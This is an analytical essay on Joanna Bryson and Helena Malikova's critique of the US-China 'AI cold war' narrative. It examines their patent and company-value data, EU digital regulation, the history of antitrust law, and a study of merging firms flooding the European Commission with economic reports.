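# Joanna Bryson on AI Geopolitics, Digital Sovereignty and the "AI Cold War"

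## What the AI cold war claim says and why Bryson and Malikova questioned it

The "AI cold war" is the claim that artificial intelligence is a contest between the United States and China alone, in which other powers can only take sides. The phrase spread through Western policy debate from 2018, and in Europe it often came up in arguments about whether to regulate technology companies. In *Is There an AI Cold War?*, Bryson and Malikova (2021) asked whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether some of the people repeating it wanted to stop that regulation.

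Joanna Bryson is professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy in Berlin. Bryson has degrees in psychology and AI, and taught computer science at the University of Bath from 2002 until moving to Berlin in 2020. Helena Malikova is a civil servant at the European Commission's Directorate General for Competition, the EU's antitrust authority. Malikova earlier managed the investigation into Apple's Irish taxes, which led to a claim for €13 billion, and was on the directorate's team of economists when the paper came out. Bryson did most of the writing and Malikova did most of the data analysis. Both say the paper's views are their own and not the Commission's.

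Four EU laws come up throughout the dispute:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 sets rules for how organisations handle personal data.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives online platforms duties over the content that their users post.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) stops the largest "gatekeeper" platforms from using their position against smaller competitors.
- The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves.

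Only the GDPR was in force when Bryson and Malikova wrote. The Commission had published drafts of the DSA and DMA in December 2020 and of the AI Act in April 2021. All three have since become law.

### The argument in four steps

Bryson and Malikova piece the narrative together from many speakers. Laid out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Only the United States and China count in AI.
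2. Regulating AI could tip the balance towards China, which would damage fundamental rights everywhere and shut the regulating region out of real power.
3. Europe must therefore side with the United States if it wants to stay free.
4. So Europe should not burden American companies with rules.

Someone can accept the first step without accepting the rest. The fourth step follows especially weakly from the third, since a country can be an ally of the United States and still regulate American companies. The paper's public examples, all from autumn 2020, have the same gaps in reasoning.

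On 25 September 2020 Laurent Alexandre appeared as an expert witness before the culture committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to the minutes, Alexandre said that Europe kept philosophising about the ethics of AI while a technological world war between China and the United States had already begun. Alexandre also said that Europe had "emasculated" itself with the GDPR, had no AI platform of its own, and was turning into a "technological colony" that would end up as a dictatorship. These statements strongly assert the first two steps of the AI cold war claim. But Alexandre wanted an autonomous Europe that fights its own industrial battles, and does not ask Europe to side with the United States in the passage that Bryson and Malikova quote.

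Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister of Finland and now its president, supplied the third step a month later. On a webcast panel about regulation and disruptive technologies, he said Europeans should stop pretending China would adopt their system, and that "our best bet is to work closely with the Americans, not against them". Bryson and Malikova add in a footnote that Stubb then said the EU must also keep working with China.

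Of the sources Bryson and Malikova cite, The Economist's *A grand bargain* (2020) fits worst. They cite it for the view that other countries have no alternative to fully backing the United States and its model of AI innovation. *A grand bargain* does call on democracies to team up against China, but it also says that India, the EU and Japan play crucial roles in the contest. The bargain it proposes is close to the opposite of step four, because America would make concessions in return for the alliance. Washington would accept European concerns about privacy and regulation and let other countries tax its technology giants properly.

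So none of the three takes all four steps. Bryson and Malikova say that until recently people mostly made such claims off the record. In one of the closest examples, someone told Bryson privately that the EU should add to the government support American corporations already receive. This happened at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body for which Bryson served as an expert, and readers can't check the remark. As of 2021, the complete argument combined things different people had said, some of them in private.

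Bryson and Malikova suggest that the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee may be responsible for the wide use of the term "AI cold war", even though he was protesting against the metaphor. In 2019 Lee called an AI arms race "a grave mistake" and compared the AI boom to the spread of electricity rather than to nuclear weapons in the Cold War. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, traces the term to an October 2018 Wired article, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". A month earlier, *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, had already cast doubt on the two-sided picture by comparing AI to electricity and predicting many AI races among many countries.

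### Timing and motive

Bryson and Malikova were suspicious of the AI cold war claim mostly because of its timing. They wrote that talk of an AI cold war grew in the last months before December 2020, when people in Brussels already expected the DSA and DMA drafts, and was still going on in June 2021. The new laws would change how large digital companies did business in the EU, and might send more of their revenue to the countries whose data had made them rich. Bryson and Malikova therefore asked whether at least some people were proposing or amplifying the claim to disrupt regulation. They also found it disingenuous to ask whether AI needed any regulation at all, since all commerce already takes place under rules of some kind.

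Their only evidence that a company would do this is a leaked internal Google plan from October 2020, which they cite from Espinoza (2020) in the Financial Times. Reuters (2020), which saw the plan, reported that its 18 pages set out a 60-day strategy to remove "unreasonable constraints" on Google's business from the Commission's proposal. Google planned to ask the US government and embassies to push back against Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the DSA, with the message that the new rules threatened transatlantic relations. According to The New York Times' *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators* (2020), the company also counted on "academic allies" to raise questions about the rules. Google hoped to recruit European firms too, but one of them, Booking.com, told Espinoza that its interests and Google's were "diametrically opposed".

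Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to Breton. According to Silicon UK, Pichai said nobody had shown him the plan. The campaign was part of a larger lobbying effort. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft declared spending €19 million on EU lobbying in the first half of 2020, as much as in all of 2019, according to Transparency International figures reported by The New York Times.

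The leak is good evidence that Google meant to shift the debate through third parties, but poor evidence about the AI cold war, because neither Reuters nor The New York Times mentions China in describing the plan. The arguments they list are about economic costs, the pandemic and relations with Washington.

The timing doesn't prove much either. The phrase was two years old by then, and people had plenty of other reasons to use it in 2020, such as the US government stopping foreign firms from selling chips made with American technology to Huawei, and India blocking dozens of Chinese apps. Bryson and Malikova also don't count how often people made the claim before and after the Commission's plans became known. They base the growth they describe on what they noticed in the press and at the meetings they attended.

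Better evidence for the motive came later, from Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had earlier named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI, in an essay against AI safety regulation. A 2023 timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also cited by He and Heeks, lists cases where people used the arms race argument against antitrust, privacy and accountability rules. The industry has not always agreed about the threat, however. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, quote the head of a US technology trade group who dismissed fears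 of a Chinese lead as "grounded in hysteria".

Even if someone proved the motive, the claim could still be true. A lobbyist might say that China is catching up in order to avoid a regulation, and may well be right. The same test applies to Bryson and Malikova. Malikova worked for the Commission, which had drafted the new laws and had good reason to want Europeans to believe that regulation would not hurt them geopolitically. Malikova's directorate also featured in Google's plan, which included telling the competition officials that the DSA threatened their power. Bryson and Malikova declared no competing interests, and an employer's stake doesn't refute an argument any more than a lobbyist's does. At most, motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, which Bryson and Malikova went on to do with data on patents and company values.

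### What the authors concede

Bryson and Malikova have "no doubt" that many people who take the two-sided view have real and justified security concerns, and they accept that a speaker can be sincere while others use the same words to disrupt. They say they have not proved there is no new cold war. They call China's use of technology against the Uyghurs "terrifying and abhorrent", and cite reports that the state had interned more than a tenth of the Uyghur population and demolished 65% of its religious sites. They also object to the Chinese state's aim of using AI to track and exclude people for minor antisocial behaviour, and to state-linked disinformation on foreign platforms. He and Heeks therefore put the paper in a small group of works whose authors see some legitimacy in the security case but still criticise the narrative.

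Bryson and Malikova dispute the idea that siding with the United States amounts to siding with human rights. They write that, as of 2020, the United States imprisoned a larger share of its citizens than any other country, and Black Americans made up 38% of its prisoners but 12% of its population. Its social mobility had fallen well below the EU's, and it had never secured universal health care. They also mention "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for business built on tracking people. They say observers generally blame such failings on too little regulation rather than too much.

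This comparison is probably weaker than they want it to be. It is a fair answer to anyone who treats American leadership as a guarantee of rights, but a European could accept every figure and still prefer American rules to Chinese ones. Most of the items also have nothing to do with AI, and mass imprisonment is a strange example of too little regulation, because prisons are a use of state power.

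### The race view today

The US government now publishes the claim that Bryson and Malikova had to piece together from panels and minutes in 2020. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials write that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They want allies to build on American technology, and their tasks include countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. They treat "onerous regulation" as an obstacle to winning. The Hill reported that outside observers mostly agreed the race was real and worth winning.

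The plan aims to cut American red tape, both federal and state. Washington puts pressure on Europe in other ways. Velliet (2026), of the French international relations institute IFRI, lists embassy inquiries, bans on entering the United States, and threats of tariffs and export controls, all meant to weaken the EU's digital rules. So the US government is now doing openly, and with far more leverage, what the leaked plan had Google asking it to do. Washington used to accuse the EU mainly of protectionism, but Velliet finds that officials now accuse it of censorship and deny its democratic legitimacy. Neither accusation involves China, so step four doesn't seem to depend on it.

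The most careful recent argument for the first step is *The Two Empires of AI*, a 2026 essay by Tom Tugendhat, a British politician and former security minister, and Christopher Ahlberg, co-founder of the security company Recorded Future. They define AI sovereignty strictly, as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy the most advanced systems, including for national defence, without anyone else's permission. That takes a small pool of elite researchers, vast amounts of electricity, and investors who can wait years for a return. They say only the United States and China appear to have all three. The Gulf states lack the researchers. Britain has the researchers but too little energy and capital, which is how Google came to own the London laboratory DeepMind. Continental Europe ought to have all three but keeps losing its best people to American-owned firms.

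This argument is much better than Alexandre's because a critic can check each condition country by country, but it gives little support to step two. If talent, energy and money decide who builds frontier AI, repealing European privacy law would not let Europe build it. Tugendhat and Ahlberg themselves call energy "a physical constraint, not a regulatory one". They also don't conclude that every country must pick a side. They expect some countries to align with one of the leaders and others to look for partnerships that give them influence at the margins.

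Bryson and Malikova's critique focuses on market regulation and doesn't address the military case for the cold war label. They note that forums such as the Global Partnership exclude military AI from discussion, but they largely leave it aside themselves. He and Heeks find that writers who accept the label rely heavily on the military case. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and the US and Chinese armed forces are both investing in AI. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy aims at "decisive superiority on the battlefield", while the Chinese military plans for what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

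Other critics object to the word "race". In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former US diplomat Max Scott points out that the space race had milestones such as a moon landing, whereas AI development is continuous and has no agreed finish line. The host of a 2026 podcast episode, *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, assumes that only the United States and China matter in AI, but the guest, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, finds it hard to call their relationship a race because American companies are pursuing human-level AI and beyond, while China concentrates on practical uses and wide deployment. If Chan is right, step one could be true and "cold war" could still be a bad description.

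He and Heeks collect further objections to the effects of cold war rhetoric. Each government can cite the other's military programme to justify its own, so the rhetoric may help to produce the conflict it describes. Suspicion of Chinese-American scientists has made joint research harder, and smaller countries come under pressure to choose a side. Critics also charge that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, much as American officials in the first Cold War feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. That charge became harder to make in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of the leading American ones.

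## Testing the claim with patents and company values

Bryson and Malikova began to suspect misinformation because they kept seeing the same kind of chart at policy conferences. The chart shows large technology companies as bubbles, sized by market value and grouped by continent. They reprint an example from a 2020 tweet by Mirko Schäfer, an academic who had shown the slide to twenty Dutch ambassadors. It is titled "US—EU—China", and all the Asian companies, including Japanese and South Korean ones, are grouped under the label "China". This makes China look about as strong as the United States.

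Someone added the false label after Holger Schmidt had published the original research. But Bryson and Malikova think even the original chart is misleading. It covers only two hundred "platform companies", with no clear definition of the term. It probably favours household names over firms that sell to other businesses, and regions with a few giant firms over regions with many medium-sized ones. The Economist printed a similar chart in November 2020 that at least separated China from the rest of Asia, but the magazine didn't explain how it chose the companies either.

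Bryson and Malikova compare the chart with each region's share of world GDP in 2019: 25% for the United States, 22% for the EU including the United Kingdom, and 16% for China. They reason that any strong modern economy must have a strong digital economy, so Europe ought to look much closer to the other two. This is a good reason to look for better data, but a rich region can also buy its software from abroad. Bryson and Malikova also leave the United Kingdom out of Europe's total in their own data, though the 22% includes it.

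### How they counted

The method has five steps:

1. They searched the records of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international patent applications, for companies with at least two patents in 2019 in the class G06N. This class covers "computer systems based on specific computational models". It includes many AI patents but not all, and they found no closer match in WIPO's scheme.
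2. They looked up each listed company's market capitalisation (the total value of its shares) on 10 September 2020.
3. They credited subsidiaries to their parent companies. DeepMind therefore counts as American, because Google's parent Alphabet owns it.
4. They sorted the companies into the United States, China, the European Economic Area (EEA) and the rest of the world. They used the EEA because the GDPR applies there, which puts Britain and Switzerland in the rest of the world.
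5. Volunteer master's students repeated the procedure independently, and the team triple-checked any inconsistencies.

The replication guards against copying errors, but it can't show whether the measures suit the question. Malikova and Bryson also released the data in *AI-related patents (WIPO, category G06N) and market capitalisation* (2020) so that others could check it.

The analysis leaves out public research institutes and unlisted companies, with three exceptions. France's atomic energy commission is included because its operating company, Areva, was listed. Huawei and the German engineering company Bosch were among the top fifteen patent holders, so their patents are counted, but they add nothing to the market values because they have no share price.

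### One dominant power

The EEA was about level with China on patents. The rest of the world exceeded the EEA and China combined on both patents and company values, and the United States exceeded the other three regions combined on both.

The text of the 2021 paper doesn't give full regional totals. The company values reported by He and Heeks are $1.5 billion for China and $9.8 billion for the United States, but the unit must be wrong, since Alphabet alone was worth far more. The 2021 paper's chart is in thousands of euros, so the real figures are probably €1.5 trillion and €9.8 trillion. Bryson and Malikova's caption seems to have the same error. It gives the EEA total as €586,961,000 if the German software company SAP is included, which should be about €587 billion.

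| Region | AI patents in 2019 | Company value in September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than the other three combined | Probably about €9.8 trillion |
| Rest of the world | More than China and the EEA combined | More than China and the EEA combined |
| China | About level with the EEA | Probably about €1.5 trillion |
| EEA | About level with China | About €587 billion with SAP, less without |

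If these corrections are right, the Chinese companies were worth more than twice as much as the European ones, even with SAP added. The 2021 paper calls the two regions comparable only on patents. Bryson (2023), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, also calls their market values "comparable", which the 2020 data don't support.

Newer data might support it, since Chinese technology shares fell a long way after 2020. *Human Experience and AI Regulation* cites an update by Wiebke Dorfs and Bryson, dated 2024 and marked "in preparation". The update doesn't seem to have been published. Bryson's CV from June 2025 lists Dorfs as a master's student from 2022 but includes no joint paper among the journal articles, book chapters or policy reports (Bryson, 2025). The 2023 article also says that the EU produces more AI PhDs than any comparable region. The 2021 paper has no data on PhDs, so that claim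 may depend on the missing update too.

A world in which one country outweighs all the others combined is unipolar, meaning it has one dominant power. Such a world is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States and China are evenly matched. It also undermines the idea that American companies need European help to stay ahead, which Bryson and Malikova say they see no reason to believe. They add that these companies have no reason to fear European regulation, but this is harder to conclude from the data, because a company's size is weak evidence of what a particular rule would cost it.

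The result offers no reassurance to Europeans who fear depending on the United States. Laurent Alexandre's warning that Europe was becoming a "technological colony" could be true with only one dominant power, and on these figures the United States was the obvious candidate.

The "rest of the world" result is easy to over-read because the category puts Japan, South Korea, Britain and Switzerland into one bar, and these countries don't currently act as one power. This is a bit like the bubble chart's treatment of Asia, although Bryson and Malikova label the category honestly and use it only as a comparator. Its size is also relevant to their argument that any sufficiently large market could impose rules on foreign companies as the EU does, and that the countries in such a market wouldn't have to be neighbours.

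A world can also have two dominant powers and many other capable countries. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) points out that Britain, France, India and others built nuclear weapons during the Cold War without ending the two superpowers' dominance. So the best evidence against a bipolar world in the 2021 data is the gap between the United States and China, rather than the size of the other countries.

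### Are the measures conservative?

Bryson and Malikova admit that both measures are imperfect. Some companies prefer secrecy to patents, for example, because a patent application discloses the invention. But they call the measures "conservative", because patents and market values should favour the countries described as champions in the AI cold war narrative. They also argue that if the cold war is as pervasive as people say, even a somewhat arbitrary slice of data should reveal it.

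The test works only if the data selection treats the United States and China alike. Both measures favor the United States, but several of the choices count against China.

The biggest problem is the use of international filings. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Global Perspective on Patenting of AI Technologies*, a law firm's summary of a WIPO report, China produced more than 38,000 families of generative AI patents (groups of filings for the same invention) between 2014 and 2023, and the United States around 6,300. Yet applicants from all countries made only about 7,700 filings through WIPO's international route. finews.asia's *China Holds Almost All the World’s AI Patents* reports that most Chinese applications seek protection only in mainland China. Counting only WIPO filings therefore excludes most Chinese patents from the comparison.

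There is a reasonable case for using WIPO filings. International protection costs extra, so companies tend to seek it for inventions they expect to be worth something abroad. Other inventors also cite Chinese patents less. In its 2024 data, R&D World reports averages of 6.26 citations per patent for Japanese companies and 3.12 for South Korean ones, both well above the Chinese rate. WIPO filings may well be a better guide to valuable inventions than a raw count. But they are then a stricter test for China, so using them is the opposite of conservative when the question is whether China is a second pole.

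Broader patent counts do give a two-sided picture. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, finds an "increasingly bipolar" landscape and considers whether Europe is an independent pole, a partner of the United States or a "peripheral follower". In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a new method for identifying AI patents because the US government's classifier caught fewer than 40% of them, and nearly 60% of the patents it flagged were not AI patents. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of their work by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, ranks China first.

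Fang and colleagues also find that Chinese inventors cite American frontier research far more than Americans cite Chinese research, so the raw totals probably overstate how far China has caught up, while the WIPO totals understate it.

They also found that large private companies dominate American AI patenting, while universities and state-owned enterprises play a larger part in China. Bryson and Malikova count only corporations and leave out nearly all public research institutes, so they probably miss more of China's research than of America's.

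The market values also leave out major companies. Huawei, one of China's most important technology companies, and Bosch add nothing to the totals for China and Europe. SAP is excluded because it missed the two-patent threshold in a single year. The method would also have given no value to OpenAI or Anthropic while they were becoming leaders in the field, because they were private companies.

Each company that does count enters the total at its full market value, even if it is an advertising company or a carmaker with two AI patents. Fang and colleagues find that AI patents raise the market value of listed companies in both countries, so the two measures are linked, but this doesn't show how much of a company's value is due to AI. Share prices also follow fashion, as Bryson and Malikova acknowledge. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) reports growing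 concern that investors have overvalued the AI sector, and argues that China could gain in the long term if the bubble bursts.

None of this is likely to reverse the American lead in company value, since even a generous estimate for Huawei would close little of the gap between €9.8 trillion and €1.5 trillion. Europe's parity with China on patents is much less secure, because it depends on the choice to count international filings by corporations.

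Bryson and Malikova note that several countries known for their ability to mount cyberattacks are missing from their charts. They take this as another weakness in the cold war narrative, since Chinese companies at least take part in the international patent system, so China is not outside the global order. That seems like a stretch, because a state can file patents and carry out cyberattacks at the same time. They also draw the more modest conclusion that their measures don't capture some dangerous forms of power. Military AI is also missing, so the results describe only commercial strength.

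### The comparison in 2026

People can now compare AI models directly, which is a better test of capability than patents or share prices. Some earlier evidence of this kind supported Bryson and Malikova. A 2024 count cited by He and Heeks put the United States first with 61 notable machine learning models and China second with 15. They also cite the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, which ranked China 23rd, but DeepSeek's success in early 2025 makes that ranking hard to take seriously as a measure of technical ability.

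In July 2026, The National (2026) reported that China seemed to have caught up in model performance, after the Beijing start-up Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3. Al Majalla more cautiously reports that China has recently narrowed the gap but the United States still leads. Either way, Bryson and Malikova's statement that people had exaggerated Chinese capacity may have been fair in 2021, but it no longer describes Chinese models well.

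The American lead in AI investment has held up better. According to Al Majalla, US companies spent $471 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, compared with $119 billion for Chinese companies and $28 billion for Britain in third place. In 2025, private AI investment in the United States approached $300 billion. China was reportedly preparing a public programme of about the same size, but spread over five years.

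China also remains dependent on foreign chips, which NDTV calls its biggest vulnerability. Washington restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Al Majalla, China has struggled to match American access to the best chips, and has concentrated on more efficient research and on building up its own computing capacity. This gives some support to the unipolar reading, because Washington has a way to hold back its main competitor. Beijing has leverage too, especially over critical minerals.

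The answer now depends on the measure. Public models suggest two leading powers, while investment and chips suggest one leader with a strong but dependent challenger. Al Majalla adds that both governments are making it harder for other countries to mix American and Chinese components, which pushes those countries towards one supplier or the other. The economist Diane Coyle disagrees that they must end up in one camp, and thinks "middle powers" can still make their own strategic choices.

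Europe's parity with China is the part of the 2021 picture that has held up worst. According to NDTV, Europe has a smaller share of AI patents than either the United States or China, although other inventors tend to cite European patents more. China now produces about 36% of the world's AI research publications, up from less than 5% in 2000. The rest of the world still matters. R&D World counts more than 1,500 AI patents each for South Korea and Japan in the first ten months of 2024, and 784 for Germany. But Al Majalla places the United States and China well ahead of their nearest rivals, and none of the 2026 evidence on models or spending puts the EU close to China.

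This weakens the case for European regulation less than it might seem to. Bryson and Malikova say that the GDPR works on foreign companies because the European market is attractive to them. That would still be true if the EEA had no AI patents.

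## Concentrated power in technology companies

In the 2021 data, American companies were worth more than those of every other region combined. Bryson thinks very large companies are a political problem whatever country they come from, because they gain power over their users and over the governments that regulate them.

Companies gain power over users through the way they supply AI. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, Bryson argues that most commercial AI is best understood as an extension of the corporation that provides it. A voice assistant does what its supplier allows, and its microphone can collect data for the supplier. Governments may then buy or steal that data. In the Carnegie Council interview *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson also worries that a company whose assistant talks in millions of homes may change how people speak, because people drift towards the speech of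 those they talk with. Bryson admits that radio did much the same and that the companies don't intend this effect.

This picture fits AI that people use over the internet. It fits open models like Moonshot's Kimi K3 less well, because anyone can download them, change them and run them without the supplier watching.

Bryson and Malikova attribute technology companies' power over governments to high market value. A highly valued company can raise more money from investors and use it to buy other companies or undercut them on price. It can also pressure politicians by hiring or firing large numbers of people in their constituencies. If the pressure works, the company gets favourable rules, subsidies or special tax treatment, which push its value up again.

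*The "Crisis" of Antitrust Economics* (Padilla, 2024) cites a count of more than 400 companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2010 and 2020. Some were "killer acquisitions", intended to shut down a future competitor. In many others, the buyer wanted to enter a new market without building its own product.

Size is less closely linked to lobbying. Much smaller companies could afford the amount the five technology giants declared spending on EU lobbying in the first half of 2020. Small businesses can also lobby very effectively together, as European farmers do. Size probably has more effect on a company's motive to lobby, since one that earns billions from a market has good reason to fight any rule that affects it. Beneke Avila, in a study summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2026), proposes that competition authorities act against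 corporate political activity where the risk of regulatory capture is high, and otherwise leave lobbying alone.

### The history of antitrust

Bryson explains the rise of the American technology giants through a history of antitrust law, which limits mergers and the abuse of dominant positions. Some of the four steps in this history are better supported than others.

**Bryson says Americans created antitrust law to protect democracy.** In her account, they concluded in the late nineteenth century that concentrated private power could undermine a democracy's ability to govern. This is partly right. Senator John Sherman, who gave his name to the Sherman Act of 1890, compared monopolists to kings. But Congress also wanted to protect farmers and small businesses, and the legal scholar Robert Bork later argued that its real aim was consumer welfare.

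**The Allies imposed similar law on Germany and Japan after 1945.** According to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, the reasoning was that a company that grows too large either takes over the government or falls under its control, and that both lead to autocracy. The Allies did break up the chemical company IG Farben, and Japan passed its Antimonopoly Act in 1947 under American occupation. But Bryson overstates what they imposed. She says they had the countries' constitutions altered to secure antitrust, but the rules were in ordinary laws. German economists also did a lot to shape West Germany's 1957 competition act, which had no merger control until 1973. The EU had no general merger control until 1989. So the history doesn't really support Bryson's complaint that Washington now resists merger laws it once demanded of Germany.

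**The Chicago School narrowed the test to consumer prices.** This group of economists and lawyers became influential in the late 1970s. Padilla, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, summarizes their main argument, which Judge Frank Easterbrook made in 1984. Easterbrook said courts should worry more about wrongly banning a useful practice than about wrongly letting a monopolist off, because a wrong ban tends to stay, while he argued that a monopolist's high prices will attract competitors. Padilla accepts that later economists have convincingly challenged this, because new competitors don't always appear. "Consumer prices" is Bryson's shorthand for consumer welfare, which can also include quality and innovation. But a test that concentrates on prices is clearly a bad fit for services that users get free.

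The 2001 settlement did not break up Microsoft. A judge had ordered a break-up in 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order while upholding the finding of illegal monopoly, and the Justice Department then settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct. Bryson calls this the first conspicuous application of Chicago ideas, but that date is too late, because the Supreme Court had already called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription" in 1979. Padilla cites a 2023 study by Thatchenkery and Katila, which found that the intervention still led to more innovation among companies building on Microsoft's platform, though it may have threatened the finances of some of them.

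Google's case has gone much the same way so far. In 2024 a federal judge found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 the judge declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

### Why Europe has no giants

Bryson concludes that Europe lacks technology giants partly because the EU kept the kind of law that the United States relaxed, so their absence doesn't prove that Europeans are bad at technology. The point about competence is fair, because a company's size is weak evidence of how skilled a region's engineers are.

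The point about policy is harder to defend, because EU merger control stops very few companies from growing. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95% without conditions. Some companies may have decided against a merger because they expected the Commission to block it, but Bryson names no European search engine or cloud company that antitrust law kept small. The EU also moved towards a more economic approach of its own from 2004. Lax American enforcement seems to explain how American giants stayed big better than it explains why Europe never produced any.

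Network effects explain some of the difference. Many digital services become more useful as more people join, so an early leader can pull far ahead, and a start-up with a large home market and one main language has an advantage. Bryson thinks people rely on this explanation too much. But network effects and weak enforcement can both contribute, since weak enforcement can let a company stay dominant after network effects have made it so. Backovsky and Bryson put Google's share of search at 80% in 2023.

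American start-ups can also raise far more money, and frontier AI has made this more important. *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet* (Rikap, 2024) reports that the EU planned to spend €3.3 billion by 2027 on "AI Factories", which give companies access to public supercomputers. That is little more than 1% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 alone. The Commission has since announced a further €20 billion for larger "gigafactories", but the gap is still enormous.

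Backovsky and Bryson overstate the evidence when they call it "long and well established" that monopoly and size stifle innovation. Silicon Continent's *What Draghi gets wrong* describes the opposing view of theorists such as Nicolas Petit, who argue that large companies compete with each other by innovating across markets. AI gives some support to both sides. The most advanced models need budgets that few companies have, but DeepSeek and Moonshot got close to the leaders despite being far smaller than Google.

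### "Spamming the regulator"

In *Spamming the regulator* (2023), Jugl, Pagel and five colleagues, including Bryson and Malikova, tested one way rich companies might wear down a regulator. They hypothesized that merging companies overload the Commission's competition directorate with reports from hired economists.

The directorate is vulnerable because companies have a right to be heard, so it has to consider everything they send. If it misses something, they can challenge its decision in court. An in-depth review lasts about six months, and officials must finish a draft decision ten working days before a committee of member states meets. A company can hire another consultancy within days, while the directorate must run a slow tender for any contract worth €60,000 or more. Its staff grew by 27% from 2005 to 2009 and then stayed level or shrank until 2020. Under this pressure, officials might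 approve a merger they would otherwise block.

The Commission itself created much of the demand for these reports. It lost three merger cases in court because of weak economic reasoning, and from 2004 it gave economics a larger role. Tommaso Valletti, its chief competition economist from 2016 to 2019, recalled that companies first sent lawyers, then consultants, and then paid professors to find details that would undermine the Commission's results.

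Jugl and colleagues made three predictions. In more recent cases, merging companies would:

1. hire more economic consultancies
2. submit more economic reports
3. submit them closer to the deadline.

The researchers collected all 108 public final decisions after in-depth reviews from 2005 to 2020. The Commission blocked 10 of these mergers, approved 62 with conditions and approved 36 unconditionally. The researchers searched each decision for signs of economic reports and recorded the references by hand. They found 327 reports, of which 247 had dates. They identified consultancies in 76 of the cases.

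For the first two predictions they used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in a version that allows for extra variation between cases:

log(expected count) = b₀ + b₁ × date + b₂ × SO

Here "date" is when the companies notified the Commission of the merger, and SO is 1 if the Commission issued a Statement of Objections (a formal list of its concerns) and 0 if it didn't. The model controls for SO because a Statement of Objections invites a detailed reply. The trend did not clearly differ between the two groups of cases in a further version that allowed it to.

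| | Consultancies per case | Reports per case |
|---|---|---|
| Increase for every 4.5 years | 38% | 35% |
| 95% interval as published | 28% to 148% | 16% to 206% |
| 95% interval implied by the standard errors | About 18% to 61% | About 7% to 71% |
| Increase with a Statement of Objections | About 77% | About 86% |

The published intervals don't match the standard errors in the study's tables. Both the published intervals and those implied by the standard errors stay above zero, so the upward trend looks real, but its size is uncertain. On the main estimates, both averages more than doubled over the period.

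Contrary to the third prediction, reports in later cases arrived slightly earlier, about 10% further from the deadline roughly every four years. This counts against the spamming interpretation, because flooding officials with reports at the last minute would have been the clearest sign of bad intent. Jugl and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid doing so because it looks too hostile.

They also compared two energy mergers. When StatoilHydro bought petrol stations from ConocoPhillips in 2008, one consultancy sent five reports, mostly early on. Officials used its maps and sales data, accepted some of its comments and rejected others. When General Electric bought Alstom's power business in 2015, at least four sets of advisers produced 23 reports. Some contradicted each other, and officials could not reproduce one claim because they were given too little data and code. The Commission also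 found that General Electric had campaigned to influence how customers answered the Commission's questionnaire.

The study shows that the workload grew, but not why. After 2004 even an honest company had good reason to submit more economic analysis, and later cases may have been harder. The counts also come from the Commission's decisions, which don't list every report, so officials may just have started to mention more of them. Two cases can't show that quality fell in general. Jugl and colleagues also didn't test whether the strategy works, because ten blocked mergers are too few.

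The study doesn't separate results by industry, so it reveals little about technology companies in particular. But *How Big Tech undermines EU competition policy*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, accuses consultancies of spamming the regulator on behalf of technology clients.

In *Expelling the Economists from EU Merger Control*, Padilla (2023) replied to the study and questioned both its evidence and its proposals. Padilla's firm, Compass Lexecon, is one of the consultancies that Jugl and colleagues name, so Padilla has an interest in the dispute. So does Malikova, whose directorate the study presents as the victim.

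The remedies aim to put the burden of sorting good evidence from bad on companies. The simplest is a page limit, which also seems the most practical, though companies would probably move material into annexes unless the limit covered those too. Jugl and colleagues also suggest a professional code for economic consultancies, like the one lawyers have, and rules against overlapping reports. They worry that anonymous academic experts can hide conflicts of interest. They also consider capping the number of consultancies, but admit that this is hard to reconcile with the right to be heard.

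### Small firms, utilities or champions

Bryson and Malikova expect a strong economy to come from many smaller companies rather than a few giants. They also imagine coalitions of small and medium-sized companies that challenge the giants' political influence. Where one large organisation serves the public better, Bryson wants governments to treat it like an electricity or telephone company. The company can stay large, and in return the government supervises it closely and may set its prices.

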